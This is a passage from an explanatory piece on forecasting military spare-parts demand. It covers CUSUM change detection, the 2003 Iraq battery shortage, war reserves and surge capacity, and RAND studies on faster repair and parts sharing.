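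The allowance pulls the total back towards zero while demand is normal, so only a lasting rise can push it past the alarm threshold. In the university lecture *Statistical Process Control*, Bourazas (2026) recommends an allowance of half the rise that the manager wants to catch. In an invented example, orders average 100 a month with a standard deviation of 20, the allowance is 10 and the threshold is 70. Average demand then rises to 140 in month 4.

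| Month | Orders | Orders − 110 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 117 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 95 | −15 | 0 |
| 4 | 131 | 21 | 21 |
| 5 | 152 | 42 | 63 |
| 6 | 138 | 28 | 91 (alarm) |

No single month reached 160, the usual limit on simpler charts that test each month separately. The CUSUM also dates the change to month 4, the month after its last zero, so the manager knows which records reflect the change.

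A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection of a real change. The delays below come from a formula that Bourazas gives, with the same allowance of 10.

| Average orders after the change | Months to alarm if false alarms come every 100 months | Months to alarm if false alarms come every 1,000 months |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 6 | 10 to 11 |
| 140 | 2 to 3 | 4 |
| 500 | 1 | 1 |

About a million of the Defense Logistics Agency's items have regular or occasional demand, so if each item's chart raised one false alarm in 100 months, the agency would get about 10,000 false alarms a month. To detect a jump to 500, the manager can set the threshold at 300, which avoids nearly all of these false alarms and still catches the jump in the first month of war, when 390 is added to the total.

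Parts that units seldom order are harder. In *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) give an approximation for the delay when false alarms are rare:

delay ≈ ln(months between false alarms) ÷ information per month

Information here measures how strongly an average month's orders favour the new level of demand over the old one. For a part whose orders rise from one a year to five, it is about 0.34 if orders arrive at random. With a false alarm every 1,000 months, the delay is 6.9 ÷ 0.34, or about 20 months. The true delay is probably shorter, because the approximation also overstates the delay for the rise from 100 to 120, giving 14 months instead of 10 or 11. Even a year would be longer than many campaigns.

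The chart also assumes that each month's orders are independent of the last. If busy months tend to follow each other, with a correlation of 0.5, a chart designed for a false alarm every 200 months produces one every 38. Bourazas recommends instead running the chart on the forecast errors of a model that accounts for the correlation. An increase in noise can also set off the chart. If the standard deviation doubles and the average stays the same, the chart raises an alarm after about 15 months.

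*DriftGuard* (2026), a system for monitoring supply-chain forecasts, combines a CUSUM with three other detectors and raises an alarm when at least three of the four agree. It detected 98% of changes, with a false-positive rate of 3% and a median delay of five days. No detector can work that quickly at a depot that counts orders once a month.

The manager's response to an alarm should depend on cost. *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified* (2026) compares an alarm on a forecast to a warning sign on a machine, which is worth repairing once the expected cost of failure exceeds the cost of the repair. A depot can apply the same reasoning by using two thresholds. It can phone units at a low threshold to ask why their orders have risen, since a call costs almost nothing, but it should require stronger evidence before signing a purchase contract.

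### Detection delay against lead time

When war triples demand for the fuel pump, the depot's 122 pumps last about four months. If the alarm comes after one month and the manager orders that day, new pumps arrive at the end of the ninth month. If the manager had known of the change immediately and ordered then, the pumps would arrive one month earlier, and the shortage would last about four months instead of five.

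*Non-Stationary Inventory Control with Lead Times* (Amiri, Sinclair and Udenio, 2026) studies automatic stock control when demand changes at unknown times. Its methods estimate the cost of each possible stock level from recorded demand and start again when those costs shift. They guarantee a limit on the average extra cost, compared with holding the best stock for current demand. If customers wait for back-ordered goods, the records show all demand, and the limit halves whenever the record becomes four times as long. If customers give up when the shelf is empty and new stock takes time to arrive, the record must become eight times as long to halve the limit, even if the number of changes is known. A better method may exist for that case, since nobody has proved that this rate is the best possible.

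The result is a good reason to record every order, including those a depot cannot fill. It is weaker evidence that a method would work in war, because the main measure compares the long-run costs of the chosen stock levels and ignores the time needed to reach them. A method that chose the right level on the first day would get a perfect score even if the shelf then stayed empty for eight months.

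### Lithium batteries in Iraq, 2003

Before the invasion of Iraq, the US Army's war plan gave better warning of the rise in battery demand than past orders could have. The Army's Communications-Electronics Command (CECOM) bought the disposable lithium batteries that powered about 60 types of radio and other equipment. In the summer of 2002, war planners consulted the command about how many batteries the operation would need. Working from the war plan, officials estimated 300,000 to 325,000 a month, according to GAO. Demand peaked at 330,600 in April 2003.

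CECOM's official forecast, which relied mainly on recent demand, averaged 36,000 batteries a month in 2002 and had reached only about 60,000 when the war began in March. Units ordered roughly 290,000 that month.

| Period | Monthly demand | Monthly output |
|---|---|---|
| October 2001 to late 2002 | about 38,000 on average | 32,000, rising to 60,000 |
| April 2003 | 330,600 | about 115,000 |
| Autumn 2003 | about 62,000 | close to 200,000 |
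| Early 2004 | about 62,000 | 250,000 |

The accurate estimate did not prevent the shortage. CECOM presented it in the autumn and in early December 2002 received $38.2 million to raise production. Batteries took six months to produce, so the first ones bought with that money would arrive in about June 2003, after major combat had ended on May 1.

An alarm based on orders would probably have come in January 2003, about five months after the planners' estimate, when demand jumped to 140,000 batteries. Army officials told GAO that earlier funding would have reduced the shortage, but it probably would not have ended it. If the money had arrived in August 2002 and output had grown at the same pace, factories would have made somewhat under 200,000 batteries in April, still far below demand. Only one company was making the main type of battery when the planners made their estimate.

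The Army's stocks were too small to fill the gap. The war reserve was supposed to hold 180,000 batteries for the first 45 days, less than a third of what units ordered in March and April. But its whole inventory, including the reserve, averaged under 15,000 during 2002 and into early 2003, enough for less than a day and a half at April's rate of demand. Back orders reached 900,000 by May.

Five days into the war, the Marines had less than two days' supply of batteries instead of the required 30. In early April they projected that their communications would deteriorate within a month if fighting continued at the same pace. The military sent all available batteries to the region, moved stocks from bases around the world, held weekly meetings to divide up the supply and told rear units to use rechargeable batteries. These measures and the end of major combat did more than new production to keep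 the shortage from getting worse.

### Wartime factors, ranges and human judgement

Armies can avoid some of these delays by deciding in advance when to stop using the peacetime forecast. A *switching rule* replaces peacetime consumption factors with wartime ones when a stated event occurs, such as an order to deploy. The US Army's model had no such rule in 2003.

The event has to come at least one lead time before the fighting. American troops began deploying in the autumn of 2002, five or six months before the invasion, which was enough warning for tires if money followed at once but too little for an item that takes a year to make. A planner can switch earlier by accepting some risk of a false start. If surplus stock costs one unit per part and a shortage costs nine, buying for war is worthwhile once

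probability of war > 1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 10%

The rule also needs a condition for switching back. Battery output peaked in early 2004 at about four times demand at the time, although the Army could use the surplus to fill its reserve.

Human override worked well for batteries and badly for tank tracks. CECOM's staff had the war plan, and their battery estimate was almost right. TACOM's staff did not have the plan, and their forecast for Abrams track shoes was a fifth of peak demand. Access to the plan is a more likely explanation for the difference than skill, though two cases cannot settle the matter.

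When nobody has a reliable plan, a range reflects the uncertainty better than a single number. Cohen, Abell and Lippiatt (1991), in *Coupling Logistics to Operations to Meet Uncertainty and the Threat (CLOUT)*, a RAND report for the US Air Force, separate ordinary variation in repeated events from uncertainty about events that do not repeat, such as how a particular war will unfold. They criticize planners for applying methods designed for ordinary variation to both, and for planning around one scenario.

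Suppose units supplied by the fuel-pump depot will need 80 pumps over eight months in peace, 240 if driving triples, or 480 if each truck also wears out pumps twice as fast. As before, a missing pump costs nine times as much as a surplus one. If the manager stocks 240 pumps and units need 480, the shortage costs as much as 2,160 surplus pumps. Stocking 440 limits the loss to the cost of 360 surplus pumps, whether 360 are left over in peace or 40 are missing in the hardest war.

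This calculation needs no probabilities, but it depends heavily on the highest demand in the range. If the hardest war required 600 pumps, the best stock would rise from 440 to 548. A planner who leaves out the worst scenario will get a lower figure that looks sufficient only because that scenario is missing.

### Reserves and spare factory capacity

Reserves are most valuable for items that take longest to replace, because stock bought in advance avoids the lead time. TACOM's war reserve manager therefore spent the available money on costly items with long production times, such as tank engines, and gave tires lower priority because factories could make them sooner. This was a reasonable choice given the inadequate funding, but the tires ran out. In October 2004 the Army had funded $562 million of its $2.3 billion requirement for war reserve parts, or 24%.

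Another way to prepare for a wrong forecast is to pay factories to keep spare capacity, as the Defense Logistics Agency did for rations after the 1991 Gulf War. Through its War Stopper programme, the agency signed contracts for surge production and invested in equipment and plants. Ration producers made 1.3 million cases in April 2003, which helped the agency avoid a backlog even though its forecast for March had been too low.

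Capacity and stock can substitute for each other. If output rises steadily until it matches wartime demand, the reserve must cover

(wartime demand − peacetime output) × months to catch up ÷ 2

If demand for batteries stayed at 330,000 a month, and output started at 60,000 a month and took a year to catch up, the reserve would need to be 1.6 million. If factories could catch up in six months, it would need to be 810,000. The Army's postwar requirement was more than 1.5 million, close to the reserve for a one-year catch-up.

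Spare capacity also reduces the damage from a wrong forecast of a war's length, because factories can keep producing after a reserve would have run out. It does little in the first weeks and helps only with products those factories can make.

### Faster repair and redistribution

Many aircraft parts are too expensive to buy in such quantities, but mechanics can repair them. RAND's Uncertainty Project of the 1980s looked for ways to rely less on forecasts of demand for these parts. Cohen and colleagues argued that buying enough spares to cover the real variation in demand would be "prohibitively expensive" even in peacetime. They focused on response time, because the longer a part takes to come back from repair, the further ahead planners have to forecast. Depot repair for priority parts took 20 to 50 days, and they wanted to cut that to a few days.

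Their proposals included letting bases repair parts for one another and share them, assuring transport, and first repairing whatever would return the most aircraft to service. In *Effective Logistics Support in the Face of Peacetime Resource Constraints*, Abell and Lippiatt (1990) added that the same measures would help in peacetime when budgets fell or contractors delivered late.

Abell, Carter and colleagues, in *Estimating Requirements for Aircraft Recoverable Spares and Depot Repair*, simulated the effects and also tested the improved forecasting methods that had cut errors by roughly 40 to 50%. The table shows the estimated share of aircraft unavailable in peacetime.

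| Measures in use | Existing forecasts, $3,709 million of spares | Improved forecasts, $3,470 million of spares |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 76.3% |
| Mechanics strip parts from other grounded aircraft | 33.0% | 33.1% |
| Bases also share parts | 17.3% | 17.2% |
| Repair and shipping also take about half as long | 3.2% | 3.6% |

Better forecasts saved $239 million with about the same availability, while faster repair and sharing of parts made far more aircraft available. The top row exaggerates the contrast, since mechanics already stripped parts from aircraft and bases already shared them. Abell and colleagues did not estimate the cost of faster repair, though they expected the benefits to exceed it.

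They also tested whether the measures could compensate for wrong forecasts. In the simulation, they bought spares for the F-16 fighter using 1986 data, then replaced the predicted failure and repair rates with those recorded in 1989. More aircraft were grounded, but with all three measures in place, availability still far exceeded the 83% goal. The changes between 1986 and 1989 happened in peacetime, so the test does not show how the system would cope with a war.

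RAND's *DRIVE (Distribution and Repair in Variable Environments)* describes a prototype for the Air Force's repair depots. A depot chooses which parts to repair and which bases to send them to according to what would do most to meet the aircraft availability goals, instead of repairing parts to meet a forecast made long before.

Suppose a repaired radio could go to either of two bases. Each expects two radio failures before the next delivery, but the first holds one spare and the second holds four. If failures occur at random, the repaired radio would raise the first base's chance of having enough spares from 41% to 68%, and the second's from 95% to 98%, so it should go to the first base. This choice still depends on a forecast, but only for the period until the next delivery, and it takes current stocks into account.

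Abell and colleagues compared DRIVE with the existing procedure for F-16 electronics and found that DRIVE's repair list matched the bases' actual stocks and expected failures much more closely. They warned that DRIVE would need cleaner data. The Air Force later used EXPRESS, a tool with the same purpose, which Williams (2012) studied in *Examining EXPRESS with Simulation*.

Pooling spare parts is another way to avoid a difficult forecast. Each squadron with a wartime role had its own kit of spares. If the kits were kept at one or a few locations, planners would still have to forecast how many squadrons would deploy, but not which ones. Abell and colleagues estimated that doing this with the F-16 kits could save up to $327 million, even with enough spares for an operation twice the size of Desert Storm.

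Responsive logistics has limits in war. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that enemies can attack transport and communications, and that bases can share parts only with nearby bases that fly the same aircraft. Faster repair also doesn't help with supplies that troops use up, such as disposable batteries and ammunition.

### Better decisions or better forecasts

In *The Army doesn't need better logistics AI. It needs better decision architecture* (2026), Matt Waller, a professor of supply chain management, argues that the Army's main problem is who decides what, including who may start a resupply, on what evidence, and within what limits when networks fail. Waller imagines two battalions that each send an emergency fuel request after the same unplanned manoeuvre. The theater headquarters, working from incomplete information, sends too many vehicles, which makes the convoys easier for an enemy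 to find. A faster forecasting system would only speed up these mistakes.

The proposed remedy comes from retail, where some suppliers monitor a shop's sales and restock it without waiting for orders. A central Army team would do the same for dispersed units, using measured consumption, and the units would have rules to follow when communications failed. This could also reduce duplicate orders and hoarding. Waller suggests a trial on one family of parts but reports no military results. The central team would also depend on networks that an enemy would attack.

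The battery case partly supports Waller. The estimate was good, but the Army took months to fund it. A rule that released money as soon as planners adopted the estimate would have helped more than a better model. But no rule about who orders batteries could have supplied 330,600 of them in April from factories making 115,000. Supplying that many would have required stock or factory capacity paid for years earlier, based on some estimate of wartime use.

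The cost of a reserve also depends on a peacetime forecast. GAO's budget figures imply a price of roughly $57 a battery, so 1.5 million batteries would cost about $86 million. They last five years on the shelf. If units use 62,000 a month, as they did after the invasion, they use up the reserve in two years, and the Army can replace the batteries as units use them. At the earlier peacetime rate of under 20,000 a month, using up the reserve would take more than six years, and at least a fifth of the batteries would expire first.
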